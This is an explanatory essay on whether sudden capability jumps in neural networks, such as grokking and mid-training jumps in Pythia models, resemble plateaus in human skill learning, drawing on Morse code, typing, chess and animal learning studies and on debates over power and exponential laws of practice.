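# Do sudden capability jumps in neural networks resemble plateaus in human skill learning?

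## What is being compared, and what would count as a resemblance?

A learning curve plots how well a learner performs a task against how much they have practised it. Psychologists have argued about the shape of these curves for more than a century, starting with those of people learning Morse code. Machine-learning researchers draw similar curves for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. Researchers in both fields have reported the same odd pattern, in which performance stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs quickly. Two curves can look alike for unrelated reasons, so before comparing them we need to agree on what they plot and what would count as a resemblance.

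The video game Space Fortress provides a good human example. In *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, Destefano and Gray (2016) had nine students play it for 31 hours each, counting eight five-minute games as an hour. The group's average score rose almost without interruption, but no individual player's did. Player 3534 stayed at about the same level from hour 15 to hour 18, did worse in hour 19, and moved up to a new level in hour 20. Gray calls the final part of such a sequence a leap, which a biographical note from the National Academies describes as performance rising far above what gradual gains would predict. The more usual word for networks is "jump", which similarly means a rise in measured performance that is much faster than the trend before it.

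### Plateaus and asymptotes

A plateau is a stretch of practice with little or no measured improvement, after which improvement resumes. An asymptote is a level that performance approaches but does not pass, however long the practice. The two differ only in what happens afterwards. If Destefano and Gray had ended their study at hour 18, Player 3534's flat scores could easily have been mistaken for an asymptote. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, an article on the history of the two ideas in psychology, says the distinction matters in practice because they call for different remedies, and what looks like a learner's limit may not be one.

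We can call a flat stretch in a learning curve a plateau only after it has ended, so known plateaus include only the flat stretches that ended. Someone trying to forecast a jump during a flat stretch can't assume that it will end too. The same problem arises with neural networks, because an engineer who stops training as soon as the curve goes flat never finds out whether it would have risen again.

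### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, whose numerical strengths are called weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the training procedure adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Nobody sets them by hand. In each step, the procedure feeds the network a batch of examples and computes a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are. For every weight, it then works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. A training run is the series of steps, often many thousands, from the starting weights to the finished network. Researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run and later test the network exactly as it was at step 20,000, which they can't do with a human learner.

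A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If p is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and if p is 0.45, the loss is 0.8.

Training loss is measured on the examples used in training, and test loss on new ones. A network generalises to the extent that it does well on the new examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the small example of adding whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Suppose the training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that has only stored these answers and one that computes the rule can both have a training loss of zero, so training loss alone cannot distinguish them. Given 2 + 4, which neither has seen, only the network that computes the rule has any basis for answering 1.

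A network's learning curve can jump even when each training step is small. A slight change in the weights can have a large effect when several parts of the network have to work together, and a test may give no credit for a skill the network has almost learned.

### Three kinds of jump in AI

Reports of sudden improvement in AI cover three different events, and the word "emergence" gets attached to all of them.

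One kind of jump is late generalisation within a single training run, which researchers call grokking. The network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then starts to get them right. Test performance stays flat during the delay, even though the network already looks finished if judged by its training loss.

A mid-run jump differs because the network has not yet mastered the skill on any examples, old or new, when the stall begins. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such jumps in Pythia, a family of research language models. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size. Runs of the same size differed in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. One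 task was to continue a repeated string. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The step at which models learned the skill varied considerably between seeds. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Some of the smaller models had not learned the task when training ended at step 143,000.

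The last event is a between-model jump, in which a larger or newer model can do something that earlier models could not. Under the standard definition, which Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified mathematical models of training, quotes this definition. The horizontal axis of such a curve is model size, and each point is a different network with its own training run. The human counterpart would be a plot of exam marks with a different pupil at each point. If the sixth pupil does far better than the fifth, that doesn't mean either pupil suddenly improved. Grokking and mid-run jumps can be compared directly with human plateaus because each occurs in a single learner over the course of practice, but comparing a between-model jump with a plateau would need further argument.

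A jump found by comparing different learners can also have other explanations, including chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on some tasks, runs that differ only in random seed fall into two clusters, one of high performers and one of low. A curve based on a single run per model size will therefore jump wherever it happens to pass from the low cluster to the high one. Newer models also differ from older ones in more than size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training and from extra computation when the models are used.

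Even so, jumps within a training run may produce some of the jumps between models. Suppose larger models acquire an ability earlier in training, as Baherwani and colleagues found, and every run stops at the same step. The small models may then stop before their jump and the large ones after it, in which case a plot against model size will show the ability appearing suddenly. We can't tell from runs of a fixed length whether the small models would have acquired the ability with more training.

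### Four tests of resemblance

A human plateau and a network's plateau could resemble each other in the shape of the learning curve, the cause of the stall, whether progress continues unseen during the stall, and whether anything measurable predicts the jump. They might match in one of these respects and differ in the others.

Shape is the easiest resemblance to check but the weakest evidence, because the way researchers measure and plot can create a jump or remove one. Averaging removed jumps from the Space Fortress data. A pass mark can create one. In Zhao's example, an underlying score s improves smoothly, but the test reports 0 until s reaches a threshold τ and 1 from then on, so the jump in the reported curve is a scoring effect. Grokking plots often have a logarithmic time axis, which gives steps 10,000 to 100,000 no more room than steps 10 to 100, so a late rise looks steeper than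 it would on the ordinary axis of hours in a psychologist's plot. The method used to search for plateaus can also create them. Destefano and Gray sorted each hour's score into one of four bands, which turns even a smooth curve into a staircase, so their case for a real change in Player 3534 rests mostly on other records of how the player flew and shot.

The cause of a stall is harder to establish. A person may lack some component skill, may be persisting with a poor method, or may be tired, and the score could be equally flat in each case. The most convincing evidence comes from removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the stall ends sooner. Networks allow an unusually clean version of this test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the basic tool for this, the forked run, in which researchers start several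 continuations from one checkpoint, change a single factor, and compare the resulting networks. Psychologists can't restart a person from the middle of a plateau, so claims about human causes have to rest on comparisons between people or on reconstructions from what one person did. The evidence for networks and for people will therefore rarely be equally strong.

Hidden progress is internal change towards a skill while measured performance stays flat. Psychologists have long separated learning from performance for this reason, and *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) traces the distinction to experiments with rats. In the best-known experiment, from 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze daily for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the late-fed rats made as many errors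 as the rats that never got food. Once they found food, their errors dropped immediately to about the level of the rats fed from the start, so they had been learning the maze without showing it. The parallel with networks is loose, because these rats lacked a reason to use what they knew, whereas a network in mid-plateau may have only part of what it needs.

With networks, one also has to ask how well hidden the progress was. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question but some wrong answer stays slightly more likely, its accuracy remains zero. Its loss, however, falls from 4.6 to 0.8, so a plot of the loss would have shown the improvement. Progress is better hidden in grokking, where the test loss also stays high while, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, the parts of the network that will later produce correct answers form gradually.

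Hidden progress can give warning of a jump only if someone can recognise it beforehand. Researchers usually work out what to measure by analysing the structure of the finished network, then check saved checkpoints to see when that structure began to form. This can establish that something changed before the jump, but not that anybody could have recognised the change at the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. This matters in practice because, if a little more training can bring a new ability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

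### Lead time and false alarms

An invented example helps show what a useful warning would need. Out of 100 training runs, 10 end in a jump. An alarm based on some internal measurement sounds before all 10 jumps, but it also sounds in 10 runs that have no jump.

| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 10 |
| No alarm | 0 | 80 |

The alarm caught all 10 jumps, but half of its 20 warnings were false. A warning is still informative, because it raises the chance of a jump in a given run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. Catching every jump isn't enough to make an alarm informative, since one that sounded in all 100 runs would also do that, with 90 false alarms.

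A researcher who looked only at the 10 runs that jumped would find a warning before every jump and might conclude that the warning was perfectly reliable. False alarms appear only in runs without a jump, which people who study jumps have little reason to collect. The small Pythia models that never learned to continue the repeated string are useful because they can reveal false alarms.

Lead time is how far ahead of a jump the warning comes, measured in the curve's units, which may be hours of practice, training steps, or the difference in size between the last model without the ability and the first one with it. The lead time needed depends on how often anyone checks for the warning. If researchers test a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the warning sign first appears 300 steps before the jump, then about 70% of the time the first checkpoint to show it will come after the jump.

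A more sensitive alarm tends to sound earlier and to be wrong more often, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by Biderman and colleagues on predicting whether a language model will memorise a particular passage of its training text. They judged a missed warning worse than a false alarm, because a missed warning means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. For a piano student told that a breakthrough is near, a false alarm might be the worse error if it means another year with a bad technique.

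A run counted as a false alarm because it was still flat when training stopped might have jumped later, as Player 3534 did after hour 18. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless researchers also state how long the runs lasted.

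## Did learners of Morse code stall before they leapt ahead?

The idea that learners stall before they leap ahead comes largely from two papers on telegraphy by William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter of Indiana University, published in 1897 and 1899. Bryan helped found experimental psychology in the United States. Harter had worked as a telegraph operator, so he could test learners himself and already knew what operators believed about how people learned the code.

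Telegraph operators learned to send messages by tapping out each letter on a key as a pattern of dots and dashes, and to receive messages by interpreting the clicks they heard. For the 1897 paper, Bryan and Harter questioned working operators about how they had learned, and Harter followed two students, Will Reynolds and Edyth Balsley, at the Western Union office in Brookville, Indiana. He measured how many letters a minute they could send and receive every week for most of a year.

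The curve that later textbooks reproduced shows the progress of one person, Reynolds. His sending speed rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, with no marked stall. His receiving speed rose more slowly from the start. According to Robert Woodworth's 1921 textbook *Psychology*, it leveled off after about four months, hardly changed for about two, then rose rapidly for several more months. The plateau was just below the minimum speed required on a main telegraph line, so a student who gave up at that point had practiced for months and still couldn't get a job there.

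### Letters, words and connected text

The 1897 curves showed a stall but gave little indication of its cause. For the 1899 paper, Bryan and Harter split receiving into parts by testing another learner, John Shaw, on three kinds of material: letters that did not form words, words that did not form sentences, and ordinary connected text. They again measured all three speeds in letters per minute, so the speeds can be compared directly. If a receiver handles each letter separately, the three speeds should be about the same. If the receiver has learned to hear whole words, words should go faster than loose letters, and if he has also formed habits for phrases, connected text should go faster still.

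Shaw improved on letters, words and connected text from early on. For many months most of the gain was in letters and words, and his speed on connected text depended mainly on how fast he could take those in. His higher skills improved rapidly only once his letter and word habits were well fixed.

The comparison is clever, but it can't quite isolate a habit of hearing phrases. Someone who has received "the train will arrive at" can guess a good deal about what comes next, even without special skill in code. The three tests show that the structure of language helped Shaw, and helped him more later on, but not how much of that help came from new listening habits and how much from having attention to spare for guessing. The tests also cover only one learner.

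### The hierarchy of habits

Bryan and Harter's explanation was that receiving code is a stack of habits, each built from the ones below it. A beginner has to attend to the dots and dashes and work out each letter. Operators said that a beginner "hustles for the letters". With practice, the learner hears each letter as a unit and can attend to words, then to several words at a time. Experts give the code almost no attention. Many preferred to write several words behind the instrument, which would be impossible for anyone who had to work out each letter as it came.

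The plateau follows from a limit on attention. Receiving speed rises while the learner is still improving at letters and words. Eventually these lower-level habits approach their maximum speed, but they still take up the learner's attention, leaving none free to build higher-level ones, so receiving speed stays flat. Practice during this period makes the lower-level habits more automatic without making them much faster. Once they need little attention, the learner can work on phrases, and speed rises again.

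On this account, learners keep improving during a plateau. The lower habits come to take less attention, but a test of receiving speed doesn't measure that.

The account predicts that higher habits develop mostly after the lower ones they use, with a plateau after one layer levels off and before the next starts to improve quickly. During the plateau, a learner's speed on unconnected letters should already be near its limit. Afterwards, speed on connected text should rise much more than speed on unconnected letters. Drilling the lower habits until they are automatic should also shorten the plateau.

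A skill with several layers need not produce a plateau at every boundary between them. Bryan and Harter reported none between letters and words, because learners very soon worked on both at once. The same layers can produce a plateau or not, depending on when the habits of the next layer start to grow. Suppose letter and word habits can take a learner to 60 letters a minute by week 16 and no further, and phrase habits can add another 40. If the phrase habits start to grow in week 12, the learner's speed keeps rising after week 16. If they can't start until week 24, it stays flat for eight weeks.

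The claim that skill is layered is separate from the claim that learners stall between layers. Skill could be layered even if Reynolds's plateau was a fluke, and a learner who is bored or badly taught may stall at a task that has no layers.

### Looking for the plateau again

Typing was the obvious skill to study next because it also involves letters, words and phrases. William Book's *The Psychology of Skill* (1908) reported plateaus in learning to type, but explained them mainly by lapses in attention and effort. If Book was right, typists stalled because they had stopped trying hard, not because of the structure of the skill. Plateaus in typing therefore give only weak support to the hierarchy of habits.

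Teachers of Morse code went on believing in the stall. *Break 10 WPM Code Barrier* (*Popular Electronics*, 1974) asked instructors about a "hump" at around 10 words a minute, and all of them had an explanation. Some said that students had to switch from copying letters to copying words at this speed. Others thought the switch was a coincidence and the hump had another cause. The US Navy leaned towards the second view and suspected that only some people can copy fast code. If so, the hump would be an asymptote for everyone else, even though it looked like a plateau in those who got past it.

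Accounts disagree about when learners switch from hearing letters to hearing words. Rebecca Mercuri, an amateur radio operator, wrote in 2002 that learners had to hear whole words to pass a test at 20 words a minute. She described an earlier barrier at 10 words a minute, where they had to start hearing whole letters instead of dots and dashes. The 1974 instructors also describe a barrier at 10, but they attribute it to a different change in what learners hear. Reports like these are decent evidence that many learners get stuck, but poor evidence of why, because an instructor who has heard of the letter-to-word switch will naturally see it in a struggling student.

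The psychologist Charles Watson (2002) doubted the original plateaus in a reply to Mercuri on a mailing list for hearing researchers. He wrote that, statistically, they seem to be "more in the eye of the beholder". He was more impressed by how much the learners changed over months of training, five or six days a week, and that they had reached no clear upper limit by the end.

A learner who improves steadily can appear to stall if the test results are noisy. Suppose that someone's true speed rises by 1 letter a minute every week, but that weekly test results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 letters a minute, because of nerves, tiredness or an awkward passage. A line fitted through eight tests, or about two months of results, has a slope with a standard error of about 0.8 letters a minute per week, nearly as large as the improvement itself. The line will be flat or falling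 about one time in ten. A 40-week curve contains 33 overlapping eight-week stretches, and readers will notice the flattest. A single curve with one test a week is therefore weak evidence for a two-month stall. Whether Reynolds's plateau was noise depends on how much his own results scattered.

Dropouts are a further difficulty. Donald Taylor's 1943 review, *Learning Telegraphic Code*, put the share of men entering radiotelegraph schools who failed to become proficient at 30 to 60 per cent. If many of them left during a flat stretch, their curves can't show whether they were on a temporary plateau or had reached their limit.

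Taylor also stressed how much individuals differ in their ability to learn the code. According to the club, one early attempt to use these differences came from Otto Lipmann, who gave 71 people some practice on a few characters and suggested that how fast they learned at first could predict their progress over the following months. A stalled student could not have used this forecast of overall progress to tell when the stall would end.

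### Keller's phantom

The best-known attack on the plateau is Fred Keller's 1958 paper "The Phantom Plateau". As its title suggests, Keller concluded that the plateau was not real. He was a behaviourist who had taught Morse code, the skill that made the plateau famous. According to *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, he devised better ways of teaching it during the Second World War.

*Learning Morse Code Characters* (1990) describes Keller's wartime "code-voice" method and a partial replication of it. The student hears the signal for one character, writes down an answer during a short pause, and then hears the instructor name the correct character. The student therefore learns within seconds whether each answer was right. A learner listening to ordinary telegraph traffic would often have discovered a mistake much later, or not at all.

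To a behaviourist, this suggests looking for a fault in the training before explaining a flat curve by a hidden stage in the learner's mind. Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone, in *Cognitive and Instructional Theories of Impasses in Learning* (1990), cite Keller's paper for the plateau's chequered history and complain that such discussions were superficial, simply asserting that plateaus came from "poor behavioral engineering" and would not occur in any sensible course of instruction.

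Keller's objection counts against the stronger belief, common in textbooks, that a plateau is a normal stage every learner has to pass through. But even if every well-taught class improved without a stall, that would not refute Bryan and Harter, because their account also implies that better teaching should shrink the plateau. Immediate correction may make letter habits automatic sooner, freeing attention for words and phrases before progress on letters levels off. Good teaching would therefore have the same effect on the curve under either explanation, which leaves open what was happening inside a learner who stalled.

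### Trying to produce a plateau on purpose

If plateaus have a definite cause, researchers should be able to create them. Lesgold and colleagues tried to do this between 1986 and 1989. Their interest came from studies of radiologists, in which doctors in the later years of residency diagnosed X-ray films less accurately than either newer residents or senior staff. The groups were small and may have differed in ways other than experience. But a few residents took part twice, and some of them misdiagnosed films that they had diagnosed correctly earlier in their training.

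Lesgold and colleagues suspected that learners get stuck only when the material is extremely complex, its visible features match no picture of the world the learner already has, and the learner has not yet grouped the small features into larger, meaningful ones. The last condition is close to Bryan and Harter's idea of a missing layer.

Spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a voice over time, meet all three. It is hard or impossible to tell the "d" in "dig" from the first "g" in "gig" without also examining the vowel that follows, though a person might expect the part of the picture where the consonant was spoken to be enough. The useful unit runs across what looks like a boundary, so a learner who studies each segment separately may practise for a long time without improving.

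After 19 experiments with spectrograms and other cluttered displays, the team had produced some stalls, but not reliably enough to test any theory of them. Many people never learned what to look for in realistic material, so their curves stayed flat to the end, while people given simpler material learned without getting stuck. The researchers asked their sponsor not to consider an optional third year of funding, because they thought progress would need entirely different kinds of experiment.

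This failure to control plateaus does not show that there are none, and several hours in a laboratory is very short compared with the months Reynolds spent on code. Still, if building a skill in layers regularly caused stalling, one would expect stalling to be easier to produce.

A longer study has a different limitation. McMulkin, in *Description and Prediction of Long-Term Learning of a Keyboarding Task*, had five people learn 18 characters on a chord keyboard, where the typist presses several keys at once to make one character. They then practised typing numbers for about 60 hours in total. Of the equations he tried, the best fit was a smooth one:

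characters per minute on trial T = e^b₀ × T^b₁

Here b₀ and b₁ are constants fitted to the data. If b₁ were 0.3, each doubling of the number of trials would raise speed by about 23 per cent. A smooth equation can fit better than the others tested even when the data contain stalls, because it runs through the middle of them and the other equations may not have allowed for stalls either. Strings of digits also contain little like words or phrases, so Bryan and Harter would have had little reason to expect a plateau here.

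On the whole, the plateau has not replicated well as a general law of learning Morse code. Some learners do stall and then improve, and teachers have reported this too often to dismiss it. But researchers have not shown that most learners follow this pattern, that they stall at the same point, or that Bryan and Harter were right about the cause.

### Layers without plateaus

The case for layers is much better, and it doesn't depend on the shape of any learning curve. *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* cites Bryan and Harter's 1899 paper to support a contrast between novice and skilled typing. A novice reads a letter, finds the key, moves a finger to it and presses, then repeats this for the next letter. A skilled typist uses a different process, not just a faster one. Reading a whole word activates all its keystrokes together, and the finger movements overlap in time.

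Experts slow down when they lose the larger units, which supports this. In a 1986 review of research on copy typing, Timothy Salthouse reported that skilled typists slow down as the text gets closer to random letters. Their fingers and keyboard are the same as before, so part of their speed must come from familiar groups of letters. But he also reported that they type words in random order almost as fast as meaningful prose. Typists therefore seem to gain little or no speed from units larger than words, at least when they are only copying. People receiving Morse code may well use larger units, because someone who follows the meaning of a message can anticipate what is coming. Psychologists call units of this kind "chunks".

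The order in which layers develop is less certain than their existence. A typist needs some command of individual keys before typing "the" as a unit becomes a habit, but that habit can begin to form before the typist has mastered the keys. Shaw's letter and word skills grew together, which fits overlapping layers better than layers completed one at a time.

Shaw's three tests could also help distinguish the competing explanations of a stall. If a learner has stopped trying, as Book believed of his typists, speed should flatten on letters, words and connected text at once, and all three should recover together when effort returns. If Bryan and Harter were right, letter speed should level off first and stay roughly constant, and most of the later improvement should be in connected text. Giving the learner a second task during the tests could also help, because if lower habits are becoming automatic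 during the stall, that task should interfere less and less with receiving, even while receiving speed on its own hasn't changed.

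## Does practice bring smooth or stepped improvement?

Bryan and Harter drew a separate curve for each learner. Later psychologists usually averaged the results of many learners, and the averaged curves showed no plateaus. A short equation could describe these curves, and by the 1980s many psychologists treated it as a law. Researchers needed much better records of individual learners to find out whether each person improves as smoothly as the average.

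### The power law of practice

The equation is T = B × N^-α, where T is the time a task takes on practice trial N, B is the time on the first trial, and α sets how quickly the time falls. If B is 10 seconds and α is 0.4, the task takes 4.0 seconds on trial 10, 1.6 on trial 100 and 0.6 on trial 1,000. Every tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by 60 per cent, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

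On ordinary axes, the same learner's improvement seems to slow sharply. The time falls by 6 seconds over the nine trials after trial 1, by 2.4 seconds over the next 90, and by less than 1 second over the next 900. Between trials 1,000 and 1,100 it falls by only about 0.02 seconds, which would be too small to notice amid the normal variation in one person's results. The learner may feel stuck on a plateau, but no period of faster improvement will follow.

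Psychologists had known of the pattern since the 1920s, but Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made it famous with a chapter in *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), where they called it "ubiquitous". *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving, and that a power law fitted better than an exponential curve in all 15. But they fitted the curves to results averaged across participants, which later proved very important.

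### How many small steps can make a smooth curve

Newell and Rosenbloom thought that a curve found in so many different tasks must have a common cause. They proposed that learners keep combining chunks into larger ones. Skill therefore has layers in their theory, much as Bryan and Harter believed, but the theory predicts a smooth curve.

The prediction rests on three assumptions: handling a chunk takes less time than handling its parts separately, learners form chunks at a constant average rate, and large patterns recur less often than small ones. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) applied the theory to a task in which a person sees a row of ten lights, some of them on, and presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 combinations with at least one light on. A particular pattern of two neighbouring lights, such as left on and right off, turns up about once in four trials,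 and a particular pattern of all ten about once in 1,023. Progress slows even though the learner keeps forming chunks at the same rate, because the early chunks are small and help often, while later ones are larger and help only on the rare trials they fit.

Their computer model measured time in processing cycles, with 13 for each trial plus 31 for each pattern the learner had to handle. A trial handled as five patterns therefore took 168 cycles, and one handled as a single chunk took 44. The full model needed so much computation that they ran it on only nine trials, with five lights. They then used a simpler simulation to estimate times for 72,633 trials, and the estimated times followed a power law. They had to assume that the learner took only one in a hundred opportunities to form a chunk, because otherwise it would have mastered the task within about four passes through the combinations.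 The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power-law curve, but not that chunking produces the curve seen in people.

Each new chunk produces a small jump, because it immediately saves time on the trials where it applies. The overall curve looks smooth because there are many chunks and each affects only some trials. The total loss of a neural network may be smooth for a similar reason. A plateau occurs only when many later gains depend on the same missing piece. Bryan and Harter thought automatic letter habits were such a piece, but the ten-light task has no equivalent.

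### The exponential alternative

In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged the power law by fitting curves to each person separately. Their alternative was an exponential law. The two are easiest to compare if both include an asymptote, A:

power law: T = A + B × N^-α

exponential law: T = A + B × e^(-rN)

Here B is the part of the starting time that practice can remove, and r is the learning rate. Under the exponential law, each trial achieves the same share of the remaining improvement. *Playing off the curve* (Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with chess ratings. If a player starts at 1,000 points and each year closes 20 per cent of the gap to a final rating of 1,500, the player gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. Under the power law, the share shrinks with practice. With α at 0.4, a trial achieves about 4 per cent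 of the remaining improvement around trial 10, but only 0.4 per cent around trial 100. A constant share suggests a single learning process, while a shrinking share might mean that several are at work and the quick ones finish first.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found that the exponential law fitted most individual curves better, across 17 sets of data. All three later joined Evans in testing the same data again, with a method that allowed for the possibility that one equation was simply more flexible than the other. They also added versions of both laws in which fast improvement can start late. The delayed exponential law is:

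T = A + B × (τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rN))

When τ is 0, this is the ordinary exponential law, and a larger τ produces a longer delay. The table shows the time per task in seconds when A is 1, B is 5 and r is 0.1.

| Trial | No delay (τ = 0) | Delay (τ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The delayed learner improves by only 0.3 seconds in the first 20 trials, then by 3.7 seconds in the next 40. The curve is smooth but begins with something close to a plateau, so evidence that learning is smooth would not rule out stalls.

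One of the exponential laws fit best in 15 of the 17 data sets, and in 11 of those it was the delayed version. The delayed power law fit best in the other two, and the standard power law in none. Slow starts were therefore common, even though, as Evans and colleagues note, laboratory experiments usually provide the rest and good instruction that tend to remove plateaus.

Slow starts also appear over much longer periods. Gaschler and colleagues studied 1,383 German chess players who had entered tournaments by the age of 20 and kept playing for at least ten years. The exponential law fitted the first five years better than the power law for 88 per cent of them. But many of those who started youngest improved slowly at first and then faster, which neither law allows. They also played more games over time, which may explain part of the acceleration.

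### What averaging hides

William Estes had warned in 1956 that the same average curve can come from endlessly many different sets of individual curves. His point is easiest to see in an extreme case. Imagine that everyone in a group takes 10 seconds over a task until they discover a trick, and 2 seconds from then on. The share of people who have not yet discovered it by trial N is N^-0.5, which is everyone on trial 1, half the group on trial 4, a fifth on trial 25 and a tenth on trial 100. The group's average time is then:

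T = 2 + 8 × N^-0.5

This gives a group average of 10 seconds on trial 1, 6 on trial 4, 3.6 on trial 25 and 2.8 on trial 100. The average follows a power law exactly, even though each member improves in a sudden jump and nobody ever takes 3.6 seconds.

An average can also misrepresent people who improve smoothly. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) reports that averaging exponential curves tends to produce a power curve. This happens because people learn at different rates. If one learner removes 20 per cent of the remaining excess time on each trial and another removes 2 per cent, and both start with the same excess, together they remove 11 per cent on the first trial. Thirty trials later, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the pair's rate has fallen to about 2 per cent. The shrinking rate looks like a power law, but each learner still removes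 the same share of their own remaining excess on every trial.

Newell and Rosenbloom's 15 averages are therefore weak evidence about how any one person learns. A smooth average does not prove that there are hidden leaps either, because the two exponential learners had none.

### Do individual animals learn suddenly?

In 2004, Charles Gallistel and colleagues took up Estes's problem by looking at animals one at a time. They reanalysed several experiments in which animals learned that a signal predicted an event, such as the arrival of food. Many animals hardly responded for a number of trials and then started responding quite abruptly. Gallistel and colleagues argued that the gradual curve in textbooks came from averaging animals that had started at different times. In their view, an animal gathers evidence about the signal and begins to respond when the evidence passes a threshold.

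Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tried the same approach on 23 rats and got a different result. Each rat heard a sound or saw a light for 30 seconds, 20 times a day for 18 days, and received a food pellet after every signal. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal, subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it, and fitted an equation that could describe either a sudden step or a gradual rise. One rat barely responded until trial 113, then took another 109 trials to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final rate. A more typical rat started at trial 13 and took 75 trials to make the same rise. Both rats improved gradually after some delay.

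An exponential curve with a threshold fitted about as well. In this model, the rat's learning grows from the first trial, fastest at the beginning, but the rat responds only to the extent that its learning exceeds a fixed level. The rat could therefore start responding late without any change in its learning at that point. The early trials would contain hidden progress, though Harris inferred the threshold from the shape of the curve and did not measure the learning itself. The records were also very noisy. On average, his more flexible equation explained only about 30 per cent of the variation from trial to trial, so small steps could have gone undetected.

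Other experiments have found faster changes. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, most transitions in the learning curves of 20 rodents took 10 to 20 trials, and a few took hardly more than one. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* describes monkeys that learned which hand to lift from a bar for each picture. The monkeys typically went from a mixture of right and wrong answers to near-perfect performance almost in a single step. They had to choose between two responses, whereas Harris's rats could put their heads into the tray any number of times, so part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted.

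People can differ on a single task too. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* examined how smoothly eight learners moved on a climbing wall. Four of them improved continuously, two or possibly three improved suddenly, and one did not improve.

### Lining learners up at the leap

If learners leap at different times, researchers can keep the leap in the average by lining up each person's curve at the leap. They choose a standard of success, find the block of trials where each person first reaches it and stays there, and call that block 0. They then average everyone's results in block −1, block −2 and so on to produce a backward learning curve.

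Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, first tried the backward curve on 50 imaginary learners who went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at different times. The ordinary average rose gradually, but the backward curve showed the leap. They then used it on people who had learned to sort pictures into two categories by a simple rule. In one experiment, the pictures were striped patches that differed in stripe width and angle. The standard was at least five correct answers in a block of six. Before reaching it, people averaged 56 per cent correct, barely better than guessing, and afterwards they averaged 97. Forty points of the improvement came between one block and the next. In a second experiment, with rectangles of different sizes and densities, the averages were 55 and 96 per cent.

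Backward curves can exaggerate a leap. The block just before block 0 must contain at least two mistakes, because otherwise it would have counted as part of the successful run. The method therefore selects bad luck just before the leap and good luck just after it. Smith and Ell measured this effect by simulating 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the leap, 10,000 times each. The distortion was negligible at the accuracy levels people had reached, because someone who is guessing rarely gets five out of six right and someone who is 96 per cent accurate rarely gets fewer.

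This is good evidence that individual people can stall and then improve suddenly, at least when the task is to find a simple rule. They stall until they find the rule, and then they can apply it to every picture at once. Typing or receiving code, by contrast, involves thousands of separate associations, and no single discovery could supply them all.

Smith and Ell also tested existing computer models of category learning that, like neural networks, improve by gradient descent, making small corrections after errors. None reproduced the human leaps. One model, ALCOVE, which compares each new picture with remembered ones, failed with all 8,960 combinations of settings they tried. They concluded that people do not learn rules by small corrections. That may be right, but the failure of these models does not prove it, because the Pythia models jumped even though they also learned by small corrections.

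### One curve for each strategy

People who do mental arithmetic often switch from calculating answers to remembering them. In 1998 Peter Delaney and colleagues proposed that the power law applies to practice with each strategy, not to practice with the task as a whole. If so, a person's times should follow one power curve for calculated answers and another for remembered ones.

The researchers tested this on earlier experiments in which people repeatedly saw problems such as 45 × 27, some with an invented operation in place of multiplication. Each time a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. This recorded their intended strategy on every trial, separately from how long the answer took. The researchers kept the people who had used both strategies on at least 30 per cent of trials, which gave 46 comparisons, each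 covering one person and one operation. The strategy-specific curves predicted the times better in all 46.

Some of this advantage is unsurprising because remembering is much faster than calculating, so knowing which one a person chose helps predict their time whatever the shape of the learning curve. The two strategies differed clearly in their starting times but not in how steeply their times fell. The result shows that a single curve mixes two activities, but it is weaker evidence that each activity follows its own power law.

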